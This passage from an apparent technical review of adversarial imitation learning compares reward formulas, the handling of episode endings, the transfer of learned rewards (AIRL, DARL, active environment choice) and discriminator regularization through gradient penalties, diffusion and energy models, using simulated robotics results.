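- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and the episode ends when the blue one opens.
- In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

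The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task, from three training runs per method and 20 episodes per run.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
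| Logit | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With −log(1 − D), agents almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. With log D fixed at log 0.5, the reward was the same penalty at every step and contained no information about the expert, so agents ended the episode as soon as they could. This solved Empty every time. Jena and colleagues explain that on GoToDoor such an agent goes to the nearest door, whatever its colour. On DistShift it failed in 35% of episodes, because entering the lava stops the penalties just as reaching the goal does.

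DAC is weak on the last three tasks because every ending leads to the same absorbing state with the same inputs. The discriminator therefore gives that state the same reward whether the episode succeeded or failed, and only the steps before the end can distinguish the two. As a result, the fix corrects when an agent ends an episode more reliably than how the agent ends it, which matters for any robot that can stop either by finishing its job or by breaking something. The comparison is a little unfair to DAC, because Jena and colleagues used their own version, which learned only from the current policy's behaviour. Three runs are also too few to tell 93% from 97%.

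The logit did much worse on other tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, using GAIL with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and five demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is the expert's return, −log(1 − D) scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on every task. On three walking and hopping tasks, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the logit and log D both scored 0.014, −0.004 and −0.001, respectively. All three formulas did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length.

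This pattern fits the logit reward's tendency to be negative early in training. Jena and colleagues assume an agent that can already follow the expert up to the last step. An agent that picks the expert's action in a fraction q of steps receives (2q − 1)R per step on average, which is negative until q passes one half. Until then, falling over is the quickest way to stop losing reward. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, another walking task, the logit did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3. Orsini and colleagues found that once they had switched on absorbing states, the logit was the best of the formulas on every task with computer-generated demonstrations.

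Wang concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the bias of negative rewards is much more common. The choice of tasks partly explains this. In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends early when the robot falls, so a bias towards survival helps. But even in these tasks, a positive reward is not enough. The reward exp(D), which runs from 1 to 2.72, scored −0.008 on Ant, while D itself, which runs from 0 to 1, scored 1.106. Wang guesses that an agent learns badly when even clearly wrong behaviour earns at least 1. The choice of formula is still unsettled, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for new ones.

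### Deceptive rewards in manipulation

Agents can still learn only part of a task after the reward's sign and the handling of episode endings are corrected. In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) used DAC with the logit reward to train a simulated robot arm to stack a blue block on a green one. The arm learned to hover near the green block, as the expert does at the end of a demonstration, but never learned to pick up the blue one. Ablett and colleagues call this kind of reward deceptive.

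They reproduced the failure in a task with six states and five steps. The expert reaches the first block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the second block and stays there. A shortcut goes straight to the second block with an empty gripper. The true return is +1 for the expert's path and −1 for the shortcut. A perfect discriminator gives +1 for each expert step and −1 for any other, so the expert's path earns 5. The shortcut earns 3, because its first step is wrong but its four hovering steps match the expert's.

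The learned reward therefore ranks the two paths correctly, but the agent still has to find the better one. In the worked example, it happens to try the shortcut first. In its next two attempts, it starts towards the first block, drops it and collects penalties. After three episodes, it values the shortcut at 0.49 and reaching for the block at 0.13, so it chooses the shortcut and has little reason to practise grasping. The reward is correct in the region this agent avoids, so the problem differs from that of the cart, which runs off to a region where the reward is wrong.

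Changing the reward's sign doesn't help. In the workshop version of *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2021) used the discriminator's output D, which is never negative, as the reward. DAC still failed completely at stacking, even with 54,000 expert state-action pairs.

Their remedy is to have the agent practise parts of the task. The method trains a separate discriminator and policy for each of several simpler tasks, such as opening the gripper, reaching and lifting, and a scheduler switches between the policies during an episode. All the policies learn from the same pool of experience, so the stacking policy's training data includes what happens after a successful grasp. In the 2023 experiments, with 1,000 expert pairs per task, this method reached the expert's level on three of four manipulation tasks and came close on the fourth. DAC did very poorly on all four, although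 it had as many expert pairs in total, all from the main task. The method requires someone to choose the simpler tasks and record demonstrations of each.

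## Reusing a finished discriminator to train a new policy

In the cases so far, the discriminator trained alongside the policy it rewarded. Some developers want to keep it afterwards and use it to train a new policy. A policy only copies what the expert did in one environment, but a reward might capture what the expert was trying to achieve. If someone moves a wall, or a robot loses the use of a leg, the old policy may fail, while a good reward would let the robot practise until it found another way.

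Rawat and Rust describe the same motive in economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so there is little record of how Danes behave when the tax is lower. Economists estimated the preferences behind people's car purchases and used them to simulate lower rates. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

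Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, give two reasons why a discriminator's reward fails when reused to train a new policy. The reward depends on the dynamics of the training environment, meaning the rules for which state follows each action. It also depends on the policy that the discriminator was being trained against when training stopped.

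### A reward with the old environment built in

AIRL's shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), does not change which policy is best in the training environment, so demonstrations cannot reveal whether a learned reward contains such a term. This is harmless until the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues show the problem with a reward that takes only the state and the action as inputs. To contain shaping, it has to include a prediction of the next state:

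r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward, Φ is any function of the state, and T(s,a) is the state that follows in the training environment. In an environment with different transitions, the learned reward still uses the old T.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left takes it to a room next to the goal, and going right takes it to a dead end. Reaching the goal is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be the discounted reward the best policy would collect from each state: 10 at the goal, 9 in the room next to it, 8.1 at the fork and 7.29 in the dead end. The shaped reward is then 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 for going left and 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54 for going right. Every correct action gets 0 and every mistake gets a negative reward, so the reward works well in training.

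Now a builder walls up the left passage and opens the dead end so that it leads to the goal. The action "left" leaves the robot at the fork but still earns 0. On the new route, going right earns −1.54, and walking forward where there used to be a wall earns −0.66 after discounting. Under the learned reward, the robot therefore does best by pushing against the blocked passage forever. Under the true reward, the new route earns 8.1 and pushing earns nothing. Only the outcome of going left is new, so the discriminator may have seen the fork and the action "left" thousands of times.

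### What AIRL's recovery theorem assumes

AIRL avoids the problem by making g a function of the state alone and using h for the shaping. The recovery proof by Fu and colleagues assumes deterministic dynamics, a true reward that depends only on the state, training that has fully succeeded, and an environment that is "decomposable".

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to each other.

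Suppose g differs from the true reward by a shaping term γf(s′) − f(s). Because g depends only on s, the term must be the same for every action, so all the states that can follow s must have the same f. Because the links connect all states, f must be constant, and g therefore differs from the true reward only by a constant.

A chessboard on which a robot must move to a neighbouring square at every step is not a decomposable environment. Each move changes the colour of the robot's square, so no black square is linked to a white one. Because every route alternates between the colours, a bonus for standing on black does not change the robot's behaviour, and demonstrations cannot rule it out. In a new environment where the robot can stand still, it might stay on a black square to collect the bonus.

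The environment has to be deterministic because, if the next state is random, the argument determines only the average of f over the possible next states.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to lead to the right policy under all possible dynamics. This is true of rewards that depend on the state and the action, because a reward that favours one action is wrong in an environment where all actions have the same effect. The converse is too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state. If the robot at the fork earns a shaped reward based on the state it actually reaches, it loses 0.81 each time it pushes against the wall, and the new route is best again.

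### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. Their smallest test had 16 states, four actions and random transitions. When they replaced the transitions with new random ones, the policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy trained on a state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

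In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around a wall on the left, and in the test it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. State-action rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn its body towards the goal direction and crawl on its hind legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

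For comparison, GAIL's finished policy was transferred to the new environments without retraining. It scored −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the disabled ant, which did not move forwards at all. Because this tested only the policy, it does not show how well GAIL's discriminator would work as a reward.

State-only rewards led to lower returns even without transfer. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL reached a return of 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one.

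### Mixed results from later versions

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many real tasks need a reward that depends on the action. Rewards for walking robots, for example, usually include a penalty for large torques, which a state-only reward cannot represent. Their method, EAIRL, keeps a state-action reward and uses a shaping term whose potential estimates "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence the next state. The policy also learns to seek states with high empowerment, which is meant to stop it from overfitting the demonstrations.

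They repeated both of AIRL's larger transfer tests, with five runs per method:

| Reward used in the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 | 46.1 |

On the ant, EAIRL reached 81% of the score obtained with the true reward. State-only AIRL reached 41%, the same fraction as in the original experiment. Qureshi and colleagues attribute AIRL's shortfall to its reward lacking the torque penalty, which discourages violent movement. With this reward, the robot moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps, which is closer to unsafe behaviour than a low score alone.

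EAIRL's success does not contradict the argument against state-action rewards, since the method had to work in only one new environment per test.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) combines AIRL's structured discriminator with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for unpredictability. The method imitated experts at least as well as DAC. In the altered maze, new policies trained on its state-only reward reached the goal, though results varied widely between runs. On the disabled ant, new policies did not learn to walk.

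SAC reached a return of 1,089 on the disabled ant with the true reward, so the task was learnable. Arnob still declined to conclude that the method cannot handle a changed body. The original test also changed the size of the ant's legs, and those sizes may have suited AIRL.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attributed such failures to SAC in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They learned the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, and left out SAC's bonus. They then used SAC to train the new policy. In three transfers between mazes and two to altered ants, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. They argue that SAC's bonus leaves a trace of the old policy in the reward.

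*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up with the same five transfers, instead attributes the damage to noise from reusing old experience. SAC has both features, so comparing it with PPO doesn't show which one is responsible.

Both papers also propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another. This holds unless there are two or more separate sets of states that the expert cannot leave. The follow-up proves that a large random P almost always meets the condition, and concludes that AIRL's framework is not what limits transfer. But the condition does not guarantee that AIRL recovers the reward, because P can satisfy it even when all actions have the same effect, in which case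 the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward. The case for learning the reward with PPO therefore rests on the experiments.

### What a finished discriminator has forgotten

Even in an unchanged environment, a finished discriminator can give a new policy misleading rewards. The new policy performs poorly at first, but the discriminator's most recent negative examples came from a policy that had almost matched the expert. As in the cart example, training against a later policy can raise the score of an earlier mistake. Neural networks often lose old abilities this way when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

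Luo and colleagues looked for this effect on HalfCheetah by saving GAIL's discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and saved its behaviour at every stage, from incompetent to skilled. They then scored the behaviour from every stage with every saved discriminator. Early discriminators classified the poor behaviour as non-expert. The final one often did not, and gave it a higher reward than the skilled behaviour.

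That poor behaviour came from a different policy, so some of it may never have appeared among the discriminator's own negative examples. Still, the early discriminators rejected it and the final one did not, so training had removed a useful ability to recognise it.

For four tasks, they also trained new policies from scratch in the original environment, using GAIL's final discriminator as the reward. None reached the expert's performance, although GAIL's own policies had achieved at least 97% of the expert's return. The dynamics had not changed, so dependence on the dynamics cannot explain the failure.

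### Averaging a hundred discriminators

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, addresses both causes. To counter forgetting, it saves a discriminator every five iterations and averages their rewards. Over 500 iterations, this produces 100 discriminators, including early ones that can still recognize clumsy behaviour. DARL does not use the amount of disagreement between their scores, which other methods treat as a warning.

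To reduce dependence on the dynamics, two encoder networks compress the state and the action separately before passing them to the discriminator. Another network learns to predict the next state from the compressed versions, while the encoders learn to make this prediction fail. A weight, η, controls the strength of the encoders' adversarial objective. Without information about the next state, it should be hard for the discriminator to build a shaping term into its reward.

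For the transfer tests, Luo and colleagues varied gravity from roughly half to nearly twice its normal strength. They measured "reward consistency", the share of policy updates that were improvements under both the learned and true rewards or under neither. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
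| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with all old negatives | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

On Ant, GAIL's discriminator gave the wrong direction of change in about three out of four updates. Keeping all the old negatives helped on three tasks but hurt on HalfCheetah. Ma and colleagues later used a related remedy for language models.

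The measure favors rewards that work, because each reward was judged only on the policies it had produced, and a steadily improving policy provides many easy cases where the learned and true rewards can agree. The returns are better evidence. Policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward and sometimes learned faster, while the other learned rewards failed to train a good policy.

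Luo and colleagues' ablations, which removed or varied one part at a time, suggest that both parts matter. On HalfCheetah with η = 0, a policy could learn from DARL's reward in the original environment but learned nothing from it when gravity was changed. Saving discriminators more often generally gave better results.

However, the best η was hard to predict. The chosen values ranged from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker2d to 1 on Ant, and too large a value removed information the discriminator needed. On Hopper with normal gravity, η = 0 worked better than the chosen value. A developer who cannot test in the new environment has no obvious way to set η. When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity, DARL did much worse on Ant than GAIL's old policy did without retraining.

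### Choosing where to ask the expert

DARL is designed to extract a transferable reward from demonstrations in one environment. Demonstrations from several environments can determine more of the reward, because a shaping term that fits the expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics may not fit it under another. Two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

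The method first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn. It then uses its current reward estimate to calculate how much the expert's best policy in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. An environment is informative if its best policy is sensitive to parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The method collects the next demonstration from the most informative environment, updates its estimate and repeats.

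Villin and colleagues prove a bound on how much true reward a policy loses when it trains on the estimate instead. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in any environment P is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m) + g⊥(P) · B²

The first term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Here d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and d⋆ grows with the noise in the demonstrations. The number of available environments does not appear in this rate, so adding redundant ones does not slow it.

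In the second term, B is an upper limit on the size of the true reward's parameters, and g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in P depends on parts of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments. The term is zero for the available environments. In other environments it can be positive, and more demonstrations from the available ones will not reduce it.

The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, an expert whose degree of randomness is known, and a long enough first phase. It does not cover neural-network discriminators.

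In one experiment, each method received 100 demonstrations from sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. In "evenly varied" sets, all ten environments differed strongly from one another. In "unevenly varied" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
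|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each in turn, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Policies trained on GAIL's reward did worse than behavioural cloning on both kinds of environment set, so copying the expert's actions transferred better than optimizing the discriminator's scores. The environments were small enough to need no neural-network approximation, so an undersized network cannot explain the failure. Actively choosing which environment to demonstrate in next helped most when the environments were unevenly varied, because taking each in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates.

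In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took each maze in turn. The version with a first phase, which the theorem covers, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

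## Making the reward smoother: gradient penalties, diffusion and energy models

Demonstrations from well-chosen environments add information about the reward, but each one takes an expert's time. Another approach is to keep the existing demonstrations and restrict the functions that the discriminator can learn. Most of these restrictions make its output smoother, so similar inputs get similar scores.

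### The gradient penalty

The best-known restriction adds a penalty to the discriminator's classification loss:

λ · E_{x∼ζ}[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²]

Here x is a state-action pair, ‖∇D(x)‖ is the slope of D in its steepest direction at x, k is the target slope, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty applies at points drawn from the distribution ζ. In the standard version, which comes from image generation, each point is a random point on the straight line between a pair drawn from the expert and one drawn from the policy. Common settings are k = 1 and λ = 10.

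A function is k-Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds k. The formula also penalizes slopes below k, which this condition allows. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried penalizing only slopes above k and got similar results.

### What a slope limit leaves open

In the cart example, with the expert at x = 0 and the policy at x = 1, the logits 4(0.5 − x) and 2 − 4|x| fitted the data equally well but gave 42 and −38 at x = −10. A limit on slope cannot rule out one without the other, because they are equally steep. If the logit is 2 at the expert's position and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it must lie between 1.6 and 2.4 at x = −0.1, but at x = −10 it can be anything from −38 to 42. The limit does exclude the steeper logit 8(0.5 − x), which reached 84.

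The usual penalty constrains the reward even less, because it acts on D and not on the logit. The slope of D is the slope of the logit multiplied by D(1 − D), so D can be almost flat near 0 or 1 even where the logit is still climbing. For the logit 4(0.5 − x), the slope of D is never steeper than 1. The discriminator therefore stays within the standard limit of k = 1 everywhere, including at x = −10, where GAIL's reward is 42.

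Blondé and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D). The reward's slope is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, which can grow without limit as D approaches 1. They argue that this is harmless in practice, because D starts near 0 on the policy's behaviour and rises only to about 0.5 as the policy improves. But this argument covers only behaviour the discriminator has already learned to score, and the dangerous errors are at unfamiliar state-action pairs where D is wrongly close to 1.

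The penalty also applies only at the points the program samples. In the cart example, these all lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty never acts directly at −10.

Smoothness has a mixed effect on the selection argument, which says that a policy seeks out overrated behaviour. Similar behaviours get similar reward errors, so the policy has fewer independent errors to search through. But a policy that improves in small steps can follow a broad slope in the reward more easily than it can find a narrow spike.

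### Training with and without the penalty

Off-policy versions of GAIL reuse experience from earlier policies, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. Blondé and colleagues trained such a version on simulated robots, with at most ten demonstrations and about 50 state-action pairs from each. Without a gradient penalty, agents earned almost no reward on any task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

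Two other techniques did not make up for the lack of a gradient penalty. Spectral normalization, which rescales the network's weights to limit how much each layer can stretch its input, helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's return, and label smoothing then added little.

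The penalty mattered much less when the agents learned only from fresh experience. They reached peak performance without it, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they got there sooner. On Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid, the penalty sped up learning.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how off-policy methods estimate long-term reward. These methods train a value function, whose estimate for one step should equal the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If the discriminator overfits, the reward has sharp peaks at the expert's data. These peaks carry over into the value function, and training then pushes the policy toward them. In methods that add up the rewards of a whole episode, each peak has less effect.

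A limit on the reward's slope can also limit the slope of the value function. Suppose the environment and the policy are deterministic, and a small difference between two trajectories grows by at most a factor c at each step. If the reward changes by at most δ per unit of distance, the value changes by at most

δ(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ/(1 − γc)

when γc is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the value function can be 100 times as steep as the reward. With c = 1.02, the sum is infinite and the limit disappears. This is a real possibility for a walking robot, since a slight stumble can grow into a fall. (Blondé and colleagues state a smaller bound, but their proof assumes that the square of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squares. This is false when the gradients point the same way.)

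The study also compared three places to apply the penalty: on the lines between expert and policy pairs, at expert pairs with large random noise added, and at policy pairs with the same kind of noise. All three helped in almost every environment, but applying the penalty on the lines generally gave the highest and steadiest returns. As the policy approaches the expert, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap, while the noisy versions keep smoothing a wide area that the policy may never visit again.

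To check whether the penalty worked, Blondé and colleagues measured D's slope at the pairs that the trained policy visited. Their score equals 1 where the slope is within the limit and falls towards 0 as the slope grows. It was close to 1 with the standard penalty, which confirms that the reward was smooth at those pairs, and close to 0 without a penalty. With the two noisy versions it settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the environment. The measurement does not cover pairs that the policy avoided, or show whether the reward was correct.

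### The large comparison

Blondé and colleagues concluded that the gradient penalty was necessary, though they tested it with one basic configuration of the algorithm. Orsini and colleagues varied nearly everything at once. In their first experiment, they chose 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly and trained more than 250,000 further agents, with 43 settings still varying. Smaller experiments brought the total above 500,000 agents.

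In five of the ten tasks, a simulated body walked, ran or hopped. In the other five, a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a person. The score was the average return during training, so it favoured agents that learned quickly. For each option, Orsini and colleagues reported the 95th percentile, roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

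They compared seven ways of regularizing the discriminator:

- The gradient penalty and spectral normalization limit its slope.
- Dropout randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training.
- Weight decay shrinks the network's weights.
- Mixup trains on blends of examples.
- An entropy bonus rewards uncertain outputs.
- A positive-unlabeled loss changes how the discriminator treats the policy's samples.

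Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind and about equal. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them used in adversarial imitation.

Regularization mattered most on the humanoid and robot-hand tasks. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents did very well without it, and adding it brought little or no improvement. Blondé and colleagues had tested the gradient penalty on these same four robots, so their result does not hold for every configuration.

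The discriminator's learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a regularizer. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. The two positions are compatible if training needs something to keep the discriminator from overfitting, but not necessarily a gradient penalty.

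Several conclusions changed when the demonstrations came from people. Regularization, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates helped more, and the discriminator worked better when it received only states, without actions. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human recordings have more quirks that a discriminator can use to identify them. For example, people pause to think, and some stopped before the door was fully open. Only two of the ten tasks used human data, but developers who want to train real robots will often have to rely on it.

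All these comparisons scored the policies with the environment's own reward. A high return shows that the discriminator guided the policy to good behaviour, but it is little evidence of how the discriminator would score a fall or a collision that the policy never tried. A method could therefore rank first in these comparisons and still overrate such an event.

### Treating the policy's samples as unlabeled

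A discriminator can overfit because more of its negative labels become wrong as the policy improves. GAIL labels everything the policy does as negative, including attempts that succeed. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that once many attempts succeed, the discriminator can keep separating the two classes only by using irrelevant details, such as the lighting in camera images. They propose treating the policy's samples as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures.

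Let η be the assumed share of successes in the mixture, and suppose that successes look like the expert's data. The loss on failures then equals the loss on the whole mixture minus η times the loss on expert data, with all of it labelled negative. The discriminator minimizes

η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

The maximum is needed because the true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero. The small number β allows for random variation between batches of data.

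If we solve for the ideal output as before, ignoring the maximum, we get D* = η · p_E/p_π wherever this is at most 1. If η is 0.7 and the policy matches the expert, the ideal output is 0.7 instead of 0.5. A pair that only the policy visits still gets 0, so the method does not reward a success that looks nothing like the expert's. For a pair that neither visits, every term is zero, so the output is undetermined, as in GAIL.

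Xu and Denil also apply the idea to rewards learned from human ratings, where they address unfamiliar states directly. Ratings cover only a small part of what a robot might do, and a policy can exploit the reward model's errors elsewhere, which they call reward delusions. They train a second network to recognize states where the reward model is reliable, using rated states as positive examples and states from the policy as unlabeled ones. If this network outputs 0.5 or less, the policy gets zero instead of the predicted reward. The rule assumes that predicted rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible reward.

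This filter can withhold reward from a region once the policy has visited it and supplied unlabeled examples. Before the first visit, the filter must extrapolate there, just as the reward does.

The evidence on the imitation version is mixed. Xu and Denil report that it beat a strong GAIL baseline by a large margin. Blondé and colleagues found that it did not produce expert-like behaviour in any environment they tried. On Hopper it stalled at a return of about 1,000, the same as Kostrikov and colleagues obtained with a constant reward. Orsini and colleagues found it the best regularizer on both tasks with human demonstrations, but it worked best with a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The settings that Blondé and colleagues copied from the original method may therefore have contributed to its failure in their tests.

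### A faster learning rate in theory

Regularization also has a theoretical justification. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved that it can reduce the amount of data that imitation needs. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, penalizes large rewards as well as policies that stray from a fixed reference policy. After K episodes of practice and with N expert demonstrations, its error is at most of order

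1/K + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier general guarantees shrank with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error took four times as many demonstrations and episodes. Here it takes about twice as many, even if the expert acts partly at random.

The error in this result is the distance from equilibrium in a game that includes both penalties, not the difference between the expert's true return and the policy's. Zhou and colleagues note that the fast rate does not carry over to that difference, because the penalties bias the solution. Earlier work proved that the slower rate is unavoidable in general for experts who act at random.

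The proof also applies to a more restricted learner than the ones used in robotics experiments. It assumes that the allowed value functions can represent every target the algorithm needs to fit, and it limits the complexity of the allowed rewards and value functions.

The reward penalty in the theorem differs from a gradient penalty. At each time step it is

(α/2) · (ω · E_expert[r²] + (1 − ω) · E_policy[r²])

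where α sets its strength and ω divides the weight between the two sources of data. It limits how large the reward is, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it need not make the reward smooth. If the learner can choose any reward function, the ideal reward for each pair is

r* = (p_E − p_π) / (α · (ω · p_E + (1 − ω) · p_π))

With ω = 1/2, this always lies between −2/α and 2/α, so the infinite rewards of an ideal GAIL discriminator disappear. But for a pair that neither the expert nor the policy visits, the formula is again 0/0. The penalty averages over visited pairs, so it doesn't constrain the reward anywhere else.

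The algorithm even adds a bonus to the estimated value of pairs that its past experience covers poorly, which makes the policy try them. On a physical robot, some of those trials could do damage.

### A diffusion model as the discriminator

Some designers change the network instead of adding a penalty. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove random noise from data. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a discriminator called DRAIL from such a model.

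The program adds noise to a state-action pair, and the network predicts that noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent". Let L_expert and L_agent be the squared errors of the two predictions. A pair that resembles the expert's behaviour should be easier to denoise under the expert label, so the discriminator is

D = σ(L_agent − L_expert)

where σ is the function that squashes a logit into a probability. If the errors are 0.9 under the agent label and 0.1 under the expert label, D is about 0.69. The two predictions take one denoising step each. Generating a reward through the full diffusion process would take many steps for each of the tens of millions of pairs in a typical training run.

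Lai and colleagues use D partly because prediction errors have no upper limit, and rewards with a wide range can be hard to learn from. But they then reward the policy with the logit of D, which is L_agent − L_expert. Taking the logit reverses D's squashing, so the reward has no upper limit either.

DRAIL's training does not guarantee that its diffusion model will recognize unfamiliar behaviour, even if it denoises that behaviour badly. The network learns from the ordinary classification loss, which depends only on the difference between the two denoising errors. That loss is computed only on the expert's and the policy's pairs. For any other pair, both errors could be large while their difference is either positive or negative.

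Lai and colleagues tested DRAIL on navigation, robot arms, walking robots and games. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods or came close to the best of them, and that it needed fewer demonstrations. It also did better with starting states and goals that were missing from the demonstrations. Such situations aren't necessarily in the off-data region, though, because if the policy meets them during training, the discriminator learns from them as negatives.

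The DRAIL paper also plots the learned rewards and describes DRAIL's as smoother and more robust than GAIL's. These plots show the reward itself, while the performance tests measure only the policy it produced.

### Energy functions in place of a discriminator

Researchers often use adversarial rewards to teach simulated humanoids to move naturally. The example movements usually come from motion capture, which records how a person's body moved but not what the muscles did. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a 2021 method, therefore trains its discriminator on transitions from one body state to the next. The discriminator's score rewards natural movement, and designers can add a separate reward for a task such as reaching a target.

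Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, replaced the discriminator with a network that never sees the policy's behaviour. NEAR has four steps:

1. **Add noise.** The program takes a recorded transition x and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to produce a noisy version x′. It uses 50 noise levels, from σ = 20 down to σ = 0.01.
2. **Learn an energy function.** A network learns to give each input a number, its energy, that is higher closer to the recordings. Training adjusts the network until its slope at x′ matches (x − x′)/σ², an arrow from the noisy version back towards the original. This technique is called denoising score matching.
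3. **Freeze the network.** Its weights stay fixed while the policy trains with the energy as its reward.
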